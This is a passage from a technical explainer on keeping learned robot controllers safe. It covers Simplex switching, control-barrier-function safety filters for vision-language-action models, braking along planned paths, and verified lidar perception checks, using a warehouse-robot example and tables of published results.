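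In tests, the zones stopped the rover in time when it drove at a wall at nearly full speed. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within the scanner's 100 ms cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones limited the speed in several places, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

The side zones were smaller than full speed would require because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues justify the smaller zones by noting that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. Safety then depends on the network, which the design is supposed to treat as untrusted, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The attack run ended well, but they present only individual demonstrations. They don't report violation counts with and without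 the backup, or how much of the driving time the backup was in control. Their timing measurements are therefore stronger evidence than their driving tests.

### Switching too early and too often

Every margin for a rare condition also restricts the robot on ordinary days. If the warehouse's builder allows for a wet floor by assuming braking at 1 m/s², the backup must take over at 2.4 m instead of 1.4 m. To come within half a metre of a shelf, the robot could drive at most 0.82 m/s, compared with 1.07 m/s if the builder assumed a dry floor. It would be almost a quarter slower near every shelf, even if the floor was wet only one day a year.

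Cutting the delay from 0.2 to 0.1 s reduces the takeover distance on a dry floor from 1.4 to 1.2 m. Checking the actual situation instead of applying a general rule can help more. In a test with four F-16s, the collision-avoidance networks alone kept the aircraft more than 1,600 m apart, over three times the required distance. With Mehmood and colleagues' decision module, the aircraft passed 488 m apart and stayed closer to their direct routes.

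A Simplex robot can also switch rapidly back and forth between its two controllers. Suppose the backup takes over 1.4 m from the pallet and the brakes respond at once instead of after the allowed delay. A tenth of a second later, the robot has slowed to 1.8 m/s and is 1.21 m away, while the takeover distance at that speed is 1.17 m. If the decision module used the same rule to return control, the primary would take over and speed up, and the backup would have to brake again.

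The usual remedy is a stricter condition for returning control. When Phan and colleagues' rover is at full speed, the backup takes over if the next command would leave less than 0.41 m to an obstacle, but the primary regains control only at 0.81 m. The pendulum's controller uses an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. Its backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Phan and colleagues also propose simulating the primary for a number of steps and returning control only if it wouldn't trigger another switch.

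But a strict return condition can leave the robot stuck. If a warehouse robot stops 30 cm from a pallet and its backup can only brake, it can't reach the 81 cm distance at which the primary may take over again. The backup in Phan and colleagues' rover therefore turns to a random safe heading after stopping and drives until there is enough room for the primary. This keeps the mission going without human help, but engineers have to verify the turning and driving as well as the braking.

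## How does a safety filter correct a learned policy's commands?

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. If a proposed action meets a safety condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that does. A Simplex switch gives the backup full control of the robot, whereas a filter might only slow the warehouse robot from 2 m/s to 1 m/s. Filters have greatly reduced collisions in mostly simulated tests with VLAs. But a correction can take the robot into situations that were not in its policy's training data, and the robot may then avoid the obstacle but fail the task.

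### From a distance to a speed limit

Most filters for VLAs use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, negative in unsafe states and zero on the boundary between them. If the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle, h can be the measured distance d to the obstacle minus 0.5 m.

As with a Simplex switch, acting only at the boundary would be too late, so the filter limits how fast h may fall:

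dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The builder chooses the gain γ, a positive number. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where the right-hand side is zero. If the robot always obeys the condition, h at time t is at least h(0) × e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. If a disturbance pushes the robot inside the gap, h is negative and the condition requires the robot to back out.

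When the robot drives at speed u straight towards a stationary pallet, d shrinks at the rate u. The condition becomes −u ≥ −γ(d − 0.5), or

u ≤ γ(d − 0.5).

With a measured distance of 1.5 m and a gain of 1 per second, the limit is 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 m/s. If the policy commands 2 m/s, the closest permitted command is 1 m/s. The filter first intervenes at 2.5 m, where the limit equals 2 m/s. At 1 m, it allows only 0.5 m/s.

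The gain must be low enough for the robot to brake as hard as the filter requires. A robot that follows the limit decelerates at γ × u, which at 2 m/s and a gain of 1 is 2 m/s², the most the warehouse robot can manage. With a gain of 10, the filter would not slow the robot until the pallet was 0.7 m away, and would then require a deceleration of 20 m/s². The proof would still hold for this simple model, which assumes that the robot reaches every commanded speed instantly.

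An arm or a steered vehicle needs a more general form. For most robots, engineers can write the change of the state x as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the command u affects it. By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h · [f(x) + g(x)u], so the safety condition is linear in u. At every step, the filter solves

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −γh(x).

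Minimizing a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic program, and a computer can solve one this small in a few milliseconds at most. With a single condition, the solution changes the command only in the direction that raises h most, and only as far as the condition requires. If the pallet is ahead and to the left, the robot loses some of its speed towards the pallet but keeps its sideways speed, so it passes the pallet on the right. If the pallet is directly ahead, the robot has no sideways speed to keep, so it creeps up to the 0.5 m gap and stays there.

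If the obstacle moves, the condition also includes its speed. When a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, h falls at 1 m/s even if the robot stands still. The robot must then stop at 1.5 m from the person, and at 1 m it must back away at 0.5 m/s.

### Looking further ahead

A control barrier function (CBF) condition covers only the current state and the next command, so the barrier function h must account for everything that could happen later. Finding an h for which a permitted command always exists can be hard. Predictive and reachability-based filters instead compute whether the robot can stay safe in the future.

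A predictive filter searches for short plans that stay within the limits and end in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as standing still. Among these, it chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the policy's. The robot carries out that action, and the filter searches again. This resembles the black-box Simplex design, except that the filter optimizes the plan instead of accepting or rejecting one. It can account for braking and steering limits directly, but it needs more computation per step than a CBF.

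Reachability analysis works out which states the robot can still be saved from. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, describe the Hamilton–Jacobi version, which gives each state s a value V(s). This is the smallest h that will occur from now on if the robot acts as well as it possibly can. The value satisfies

V(s) = min{h(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a)}.

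If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. For the warehouse robot, the best action near a pallet is full braking, so V is the distance to the pallet minus the braking distance minus 0.5 m. At 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the pallet, V is 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0. Ignoring delays, a filter based on V would let the robot drive at full speed until that point and then brake hard, whereas the CBF with a gain of 1 starts slowing it a metre earlier. The classical method requires known dynamics and a state with few variables, so it can't be used for most arms that work from camera images.

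Other reachability methods predict every position that the robot and the people around it could occupy in the next few moments, and check that these regions don't overlap. They don't compute V for all states, so they can run on a real arm.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

A VLA works from images, but h needs positions and shapes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, closed this gap with a system called AEGIS, which they present as the first to combine a CBF with a VLA:

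1. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of 3D points.
3. The software encloses the points in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them and represents the gripper by a second ellipsoid. The distance between the two is h.
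4. A quadratic program corrects each motion command, which takes about 0.36 ms.

The gain is 10 per second and the arm receives 20 commands per second, so each command can use up about half the remaining clearance.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, provided that the system picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose that object and the gripper. They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their own benchmark of 32 simulated scenes with an everyday object near the target or in the arm's path. With the VLA π0.5 controlling both position and rotation, AEGIS reduced collisions from 82.9% of episodes to 31.1%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because obstacles that the unfiltered arm knocks over often hide the target.

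The remaining collisions happened when the proof's conditions failed, so they don't contradict it. AEGIS sometimes identified the wrong object or got its position wrong. It also discards the farthest 20% of the points as noise, which can make the ellipsoid too small. In other cases, a part of the arm that AEGIS doesn't guard hit something.

Three filters from 2026 extend the protection. One of them, KNOWS, handles moving obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attention head in π0.5, a small part of the network that weights regions of the image, reliably indicates which object the arm is about to approach. KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle and updates all positions at every step. When the obstacles moved, collisions occurred in 27% of episodes with KNOWS, averaged over four groups of tasks, compared with 71% with a filter that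 fixed the obstacle's position at the start and 76% with no filter. In static scenes, the fixed filter allowed fewer collisions than KNOWS (21% against 27%), but it took the obstacle's position from the simulator's data.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) uses five ellipsoids to guard the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. The system follows a moving obstacle by tracking points on it from image to image. In static scenes, adding protection for the wrist and forearm reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%.

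*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. It computes h throughout the free space by solving Poisson's equation rather than by fitting ellipsoids. The resulting function is smooth, zero on every obstacle surface and positive everywhere else. The quadratic program applies the CBF condition to hundreds of points on the surfaces of the arm and the held object. Processing a grid fine enough for clutter, with 1 cm cells throughout, takes about 262 ms, but using a coarse grid with a fine one around the task reduces this to 8.5 ms.

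| Filter | Parts protected | Trials per method | Collisions, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | 1,600, simulated | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues (KNOWS), moving obstacles | Gripper | 800, simulated | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | 1,600, simulated | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
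| Agarwal and Raghunathan, six hazard conditions | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 3,744, simulated | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, SO-101 arm | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 16, real | 11 → 3 episodes | 13 → 11 episodes |

The test protocols differ, so the table shows the effect of each filter but can't be used to rank them. The collision rates without a filter are high because the scenes were built to provoke collisions and the criterion was strict. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations, an episode counts as a collision if the obstacle ends up more than 1 mm from where it should be. If only episodes in which the simulator recorded the robot touching the obstacle are counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

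In the table, only Agarwal and Raghunathan compare collision counts on a real robot. The difference between 11 and 3 episodes is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01, Fisher's exact test), but 16 episodes are too few to estimate the size of the effect well. Hu et al. and Wilkinson et al. also ran their filters on real arms, but only as demonstrations without counts.

Wilkinson and colleagues also reran the gripper-only filter from *VLSA* under their own protocol, giving it the correct obstacle. It had about three times as many episodes with collisions as their whole-arm filter (27.0% against 8.8%) but completed more tasks (68.1% against 55.5%). The share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions was similar, at 54.4% and 52.1% respectively. Whole-arm protection therefore mostly replaced the extra collisions with episodes in which the arm hit nothing but didn't finish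 its task. These made up 39% of its episodes, compared with 19% for the gripper-only filter. Accepting more unfinished tasks to avoid collisions makes sense near a person, but perhaps not when a collision would at worst knock over a milk carton.

A filter can also correct actions while the policy is still generating them. Models such as π0.5 refine each action chunk in several steps, and *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition during these steps, so that a correction can take later actions into account. It reports collisions in 17.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes and a task success rate of 81.6%, both better than correcting one finished action at a time.

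### When no action is safe

Sometimes the quadratic program has no solution. If a person is 1 m from the warehouse robot and walking towards it at 1 m/s, the filter requires the robot to reverse at 0.5 m/s, which it can't do with another pallet right behind it. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a fast obstacle may similarly require an arm to move faster than its motors allow.

When the filter finds no safe command, Park and colleagues make KNOWS stop the arm. A moving obstacle can still hit the arm, but the arm adds no speed to the collision. Agarwal and Raghunathan's implementation instead carries out the policy's original command and records the event, so the filter gives no protection in these cases. Builders should check how any filter they adopt handles this situation, because the choice makes no difference in ordinary operation and its effect may not show in average collision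 rates.

### Corrections that lead into unfamiliar states

Suppose the warehouse policy learned from recordings of people driving down the middle of the aisle. A pallet blocks the way, and the filter deflects the robot until it is 50 cm from a shelf, where the camera image is unlike any in the training data. The policy may now turn towards the shelf, so the filter has to correct it again, and the robot may never reach its destination even though it avoids every collision.

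Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm higher than in almost any training example. The policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path. Two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, each had 20 trials per task. Without a filter, the arm completed 36 of 80 trials and hit the obstacle in every trial. A CBF filter of the *VLSA* type prevented all the collisions, but the arm completed only 18 trials. With π0.5, completions fell from 15 of 40 to 2 of 40.

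A safety filter can raise or lower task success, depending on the task and the policy. It prevents collisions that would have ruined some tasks, but it causes others to fail by moving the robot into unfamiliar states. On SafeLIBERO, average success rose, but it fell on some groups of tasks. In Hu and colleagues' test, success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0% on tasks with varied target objects, often because the policy kept reaching for something the filter prevented it from touching.

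### Braking along the planned path

One remedy is to change only how fast the robot moves, not where it goes. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, do this for diffusion policies, learned policies that generate each action chunk by gradually removing noise from a random sample. Their filter, PACS, works as follows:

1. It turns the action chunk into a smooth path with a speed for every point.
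2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it calculates every position that the robot and nearby people could occupy if the robot continued briefly and then braked along the same path.
3. If these regions don't overlap, or if any contact would be too weak to hurt, the robot continues.
4. Otherwise, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

PACS always has a verified stop available, so it always has a safe action as long as people stay within the assumed speed and acceleration limits and measurement errors stay within their bounds. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so a pause doesn't by itself make its inputs unfamiliar.

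The permitted contact energy depends on the task. When the arm took a block from a moving hand, the limit was 0.265 J, or 0.014 J if it could clamp the hand. When it put a fork into a mouth, the limit was 0.001 J, the kinetic energy of a one-kilogram mass moving at 4.5 cm/s. The feeding trials that produced the figures used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. A real person took part only in a demonstration.

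Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a CBF filter on a real Franka arm that sorted blocks while a person removed others from the same table. The arm succeeded in 24 of 30 trials with PACS and 13 of 30 with the CBF filter (p ≈ 0.007, Fisher's exact test). Across all four combinations of task and policy, 30 trials each, success averaged 80% with PACS and 79% with no filter. The robot violated the safety condition 56% of the time without a filter and never with PACS. The condition counts as violated whenever a person could reach the robot while it has too much energy, even if they don't collide.

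In simulation, an object moved across the table while the robot attempted three tasks, with 100 trials of each. Success averaged 4% with the CBF filter, 69% with PACS in its strictest mode, 70% with PACS's path planning but no braking, and 91% with the policy's usual controller. Braking therefore lowered success by about one percentage point, while converting the actions into joint movements lowered it by about 21 points, mostly because of the hardest task.

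PACS works well when the hazard will soon move away. If a pallet blocks the path, the robot stops in front of it and waits as long as the policy keeps proposing the same route. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

### Demonstrations of more than one route

Huang and colleagues keep the CBF filter, which can steer around fixed obstacles, and change the training data so that the policy can cope with the detours. Every policy in their comparison learned from 200 demonstrations per task, of which 50 were the same for all. For the remaining 150, they compared three collections:

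| Additional demonstrations | Completed without a collision, with the filter |
|---|---|
| The direct route again | 18 of 80 |
| Curved or offset routes, no obstacle in the way | 57 of 80 |
| Routes over, left and right of a blocking obstacle | 66 of 80 |

The number of demonstrations was the same, so the gain came from their variety. Both varied collections beat the direct route by at least 20 percentage points in every setting with obstacles of a new size, type or position. Skills also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned from 100 varied demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones of the drawer task, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% after only ordinary demonstrations.

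A policy trained on varied demonstrations still needs the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge-task trials after training on the curved and offset routes, and in 65% after training on the routes around obstacles. When the obstacles were unfamiliar, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter, π0.5 had no collisions in any of these tests.

For the warehouse robot, this suggests recording drives along both sides of the aisle as well as the middle, even when the aisle is empty. Path-consistent braking could still handle people who step out, but neither group tested the two remedies together.

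### Filters with and without a proof

Geometric filters vary in the strength of their safety guarantees. The guarantees for AEGIS, VLPSA and PACS hold if perception supplies positions and shapes that are accurate or err on the safe side. Park and colleagues describe their barrier condition as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. Agarwal and Raghunathan treat the reduction in collisions as an empirical result because the real system moves the obstacle's ellipsoid only at intervals and approximates how the arm's links move.

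A learned filter can cover dangers that nobody has written as a formula, but it comes without a proof of safety. Tabbara and colleagues train a network, the safety critic, to estimate the Hamilton–Jacobi value of a proposed action from camera images and a safety rule in plain language. If the estimate is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter generates several alternatives, some from a second network trained to propose safe actions and some by slightly varying the original action, and picks the passing alternative closest to the original. They report fewer violations in picking, wiping and stacking tasks, and partial transfer to rules that weren't in the training data.

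The margin allows for some errors in the critic's estimates, but there is no guaranteed limit on those errors in a new scene. Training also requires a person or an automated system to label states as failures. Tabbara and colleagues evaluated eleven vision-language models for this task. If such a model fails to recognize a spill, the filter can learn the same mistake. The critic's image features also come from π0.5, so the critic could share blind spots with a robot controlled by π0.5.

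Tabbara and colleagues found that safety rules written into a VLA's instructions can have little effect on its actions, so such instructions aren't a dependable substitute for a filter. They also describe using a language model to translate the rule into geometric limits, which a conventional filter enforces. For example, "Keep the cup upright" becomes a maximum tilt angle. It can be possible to prove that the filter enforces these limits, but not that the language model translated the rule correctly.

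Some hazards are hard to express as distances or angles. For example, a kitchen robot might set a hot pan on the table beside a child. The arm never comes near the child, the pan touches only the table, and h stays positive throughout. A builder could require hot objects to stay farther from children, but a depth camera doesn't measure heat, and someone would have to think of the rule beforehand. Tabbara and colleagues list other cases, such as placing a heavy item on a fragile surface, destabilizing a stack or leaving a container where it may tip over. A filter may not prevent drops either. KNOWS corrects the gripper's movement but passes on the command to open it unchanged, so it wouldn't stop the arm from letting go of a glass in mid-air.

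## What protects the robot when its perception is wrong?

A verified backup controller or a safety filter protects the robot only from obstacles that its software has detected. One remedy is a second, much simpler detector that engineers can analyse mathematically and that triggers the brakes when the learned detector misses an obstacle. Builders can also add a margin for measurement error, or block any movement unless the perception system supplies evidence that the path is clear. None of these works in all conditions, and some materials cause all three to fail.

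### How a missed obstacle passes every check

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s towards a black pallet 1.5 m away, but its learned detector detects only the wall 20 m ahead. A Simplex decision module calculates that the robot needs 1.4 m to stop and has 20 m, so it leaves the learned policy in control. A safety filter that keeps a 0.5 m gap with a gain of 1 per second should limit the robot to 1 m/s at the pallet's actual distance. Using 20 m instead, it calculates a limit of 19.5 m/s and does not slow the robot. Both calculations are correct for the estimated distance, but the estimate is wrong, and the robot hits the pallet at 2 m/s.

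*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in terms of a trusted base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the safety argument to hold. The original Simplex design removes the learned controller from the trusted base but leaves the perception software in it.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, all with published investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash attenuator in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. The researchers don't claim that these errors alone caused the crashes.

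### A detector with a known limit

To stop in time, a robot needs to measure how far away an obstacle is and which part of the path it blocks, without having to identify the obstacle. A detector for this can safely report obstacles as closer than they are, because that only makes the robot brake early, but it must not report them as much farther away.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses an existing algorithm of this kind, Depth Clustering, which uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of beams, and each beam meets the ground a little farther out than the one below. The algorithm works its way up each column of measured points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. On flat ground the slope is zero, and a jump of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle.

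If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the slope between those two points is 90 degrees. It therefore rises from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, one of which must be at least 45 degrees, so the algorithm can't mistake the obstacle for ground. Any obstacle tall enough to catch two beams is safe from this error. The vertical gap between beams grows with distance, and so does the height an obstacle needs. Bansal and colleagues simplify the result to a straight line. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

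y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the 64-beam lidar on Waymo's cars, the minimum height stayed below 0.5 m out to 75 m.

If the warehouse robot's lidar has beams half a degree apart, the gap between them grows by about 0.9 cm per metre of distance. An obstacle must be at least two gaps tall to be sure of being hit by two beams, so the guarantee covers a 14 cm tall empty pallet within about 8 m. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the same kind of bound to an air taxi.

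The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits something solid returns a measurable signal, which excludes fog, dust and rain as well as very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. If the film on the black pallet absorbs the laser light, the guarantee doesn't cover that pallet. The obstacle must also be wide enough to catch a beam (17 cm at 75 m on the Waymo car), and at least one beam must hit the ground in front of it. On that car, this rules out anything within 6.7 m of the main lidar, so other sensors have to cover the area. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from ground, not the later steps that remove noise and group points into objects.

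Bansal and colleagues also ran the whole algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected those too. In 153 cases the human-made label was too large or out of place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. If the 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because the same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames.

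### From detection range to speed limit

Perception Simplex runs this lidar detector next to ordinary learned driving software. Whenever either one updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer goes through three steps:

1. It checks whether the learned detector has reported something that covers each lidar obstacle.
2. If not, it checks whether the vehicle could collide with that obstacle before coming to a stop.
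3. If so, it brakes.

This works only if the vehicle can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Solving the stopping-distance formula from the Simplex section for speed gives the limit

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the deceleration, L the total delay and D the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin. Bansal and colleagues applied the rule to a simulated car that had to avoid the back of another car, 0.75 m tall. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, they got a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. Working backwards, D is about 21 m, even though the simulated lidar could measure up to 100 m. The gaps between its 32 beams limited the speed, not its range.

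The assumed delay looks too short. In the same paper's measurements, the lidar detector took up to 38 ms and the decision logic up to 10 ms. Including both lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s, and adding a wait of up to 0.1 s for the next lidar scan would lower it to 16.7 m/s. Bad weather has a much larger effect. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. That would limit the car to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog, and the car would have to recognise the fog before it could slow down.

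The team tested the design in about 2,400 simulated approaches to a stationary vehicle, starting at 5 to 40 m/s and 10 to 100 m away. In one configuration, they deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output. In another, the car braked immediately, which is the best any safety system could do. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the two configurations had the same outcomes. Both collided when there was no room to stop, such as at 15 m/s from 10 m away. Above that 17.71 m/s threshold, the car with the deleted obstacle collided more often.

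The safety layer acts only on obstacles the learned detector has missed. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps into the road and the car brakes because the learned detector has missed it. Once the detector reports the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. They accept this because swerving might cause a worse crash, and the safety layer can't determine whether it would. The warehouse robot would therefore still need a Simplex switch or a filter in case its policy drives it at a pallet the detector has reported.

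### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked beside the road. A learned lane detector could prevent this, but safety standards don't allow a safety layer to depend on unverified software. *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, shows when a safety layer can depend on such software and still keep its safety guarantee.

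The paper draws the software as a graph whose arrows show where one function's fault can spread to another. It then sorts the learned functions by their position relative to the learned obstacle detector:

- An independent function has no directed path to or from the obstacle detector. The safety layer may use its output. If the obstacle detector fails and the independent function is correct, the safety layer still prevents the failure.
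- An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector. The safety layer may not use it, because one fault could then disable both the learned detector and its check.
- A downstream function uses the obstacle detector's output. The paper excludes these functions because they would create a loop, which its method can't analyse.

The paper classifies lane detection as independent. With lane information, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores any elsewhere.

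The guarantee does not cover cases in which lane and obstacle detection are both wrong. For these, the paper derives the probability of a system failure from three other probabilities: that a lane error causes a failure by itself (f₁), that a missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes (f₂), and that a lane error spreads to the safety layer (f₃). The last column uses made-up values of f₁ = 10%, f₂ = 50% and f₃ = 50%.

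| Design | Probability of failure when both are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 55% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| With lane information | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 32.5% |

The paper calls the added risk marginal, but that depends on f₂ and f₃, which it doesn't measure.

The tests used the CARLA simulator, with ten runs per condition. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the car's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the lane, the car collided in every run with the learned software alone and in none with either safety design, though with both designs the emergency stop ended every run before the car reached its destination.

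When the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane, no design had a collision. The learned software completed all ten runs, Perception Simplex completed one, and the version with lane information completed seven. The difference between one and seven is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test), but all the runs repeat one scenario, which was chosen to show this difference.

The safety layer can also pass missed obstacles to the planner, so that the planner can steer around them in time. In a separate test of this in the nuPlan simulator, 29 of 39 runs finished. The paper compares this with the CARLA runs, none of which finished when an obstacle was in the lane. The CARLA runs used different driving software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from sending obstacles to the planner.

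### Separate outputs with a shared cause

The guarantee explicitly assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. It also holds for obstacles that move away from the car, which covers much motorway driving, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The claim of independence is weaker. The lane and obstacle estimates in the test both came from TransFuser++, a single network that processes camera images and lidar data. Neither output feeds the other, so there is no directed path between them, which satisfies the paper's definition of independence. But both depend on the same images and shared parts of the network, so glare from a low sun could hide both a parked car and the lane markings. A fault in the shared part can reach the safety layer through the lane estimate, much as it could through the upstream connection that the paper prohibits.

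The theorem remains true because it only covers cases in which lane detection is correct. The protection it offers depends on how often lane detection is wrong when the obstacle detector misses an obstacle. As with two obstacle detectors, even a weak correlation between the errors can make joint failures many times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent.

*Synergistic Simplex* answers that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. This is only partly convincing. A lane boundary that is half a metre off for one second may do no harm while the car drives straight ahead. But if the error makes a parked car ahead appear to be in the adjacent lane, the safety layer only releases the throttle, where Perception Simplex would have braked. Injecting lane errors and missed obstacles together would show how much this matters. A builder could get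 the lane boundaries from a stored map, or from a separate network with its own camera. In a warehouse, where the aisles rarely move, a map seems the easier choice.

### Margins for measurement error

Perception can also find an obstacle but get its position slightly wrong. Dean, Taylor and colleagues extend the safety filter to this case in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020). They assume the estimated state is within a known distance ε of the true one, and tighten the barrier condition enough to cover every state within that distance.

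For the warehouse robot, the speed limit changes from γ(d − 0.5) to

u ≤ γ(d − ε − 0.5),

where d is now the measured distance. With ε = 0.1 m and a gain γ of 1 per second, a robot that measures 1.5 m may drive at 0.9 m/s instead of 1 m/s. For robots with more complicated dynamics, the margin also grows with the size of the command, because an error in the state can make the effect of a command uncertain. A computer can still find the closest permitted command at every step. If ε is too large, however, there may be no permitted command. In practice, engineers often let the filter break the condition at a high penalty, and the strict guarantee is then lost.

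Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated its position and tilt. The Segway left the safe range of tilt with an ordinary filter, but stayed within it from the same starting point when the filter included an error margin of 0.2. The largest error in the second run was 0.201, slightly above the margin, so the guarantee did not strictly apply at that point, although the Segway stayed safe. A single run of each filter is little evidence of how often the method works.

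Finding ε is hard because the guarantee needs a limit on the error in every situation, while developers of learned models usually measure the average error. Dean and colleagues propose a model in which the limit is smaller where more training data is nearby, and they use it to work out where to collect more.

No practical ε is large enough to cover the error from a missed pallet, and the same is true of the margins of a Simplex switch. In the opening example the error was 18.5 m, and with a margin that large the robot could never drive towards anything it measured as closer than 19 m.

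### Evidence that the path is clear

Perception Simplex lets the car keep driving unless the lidar detector finds a missed obstacle. Jackson and colleagues reverse this default in certified control, which requires the learned system to send a certificate with each proposed action. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks or replaces the action if it fails.

For driving straight ahead, the certificate contains lidar points chosen by the learned system. Each point shows that a beam travelled to it without hitting anything on the way. If the points cover the cross-section of the path densely enough and all lie far enough away, there is no room for an obstacle above a certain size. The lidar signs its measurements cryptographically, so the learned system can't invent points.

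If the learned detector misses the pallet, the robot still has to produce points from beyond it before it can move. The pallet stops the beams, so no such points exist and the monitor blocks the movement. This should work even if black film absorbs the beams, because the monitor doesn't treat a missing measurement as evidence of free space. The same rule could stop a robot in front of a harmless surface that returns too little light.

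Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception, as Perception Simplex later did, but rejected the idea. They argue that in a car, such a monitor can't meet all three of their requirements, which are to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, many beams hit snowflakes near the lidar. A monitor that brakes when 10% of the beams return early will stop on an empty road, and will still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10%. A filter that recognises snowflakes could solve this but would be hard to verify. In certified control, the learned system does the filtering by choosing beams that passed between the flakes, and the monitor only checks its choice.

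The single completed run beside the parked obstacle fits their argument, since Perception Simplex was verifiable there but intervened too often. Adding lane information removed most of the excess interventions, but a wrong lane estimate can prevent braking. A bad selection of lidar points can only cause an unnecessary stop if the check is sound. Jackson and colleagues built a lidar version for a race car and formally verified its check. They also designed certificates for following a lane with a camera, but had not yet verified them.

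The table applies the three approaches to faults in the warehouse. It assumes that the robot's ordinary detector uses a camera and that each approach works alone.

| Fault | Lidar detector that triggers braking | Barrier with error margin | Certificate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector misses an ordinary pallet | Brakes | No protection | Blocks the movement |
| It misses a pallet whose film absorbs laser light | Not guaranteed | No protection | Blocks the movement |
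| It misses a glass panel that the beams pass through | No protection | No protection | No protection |
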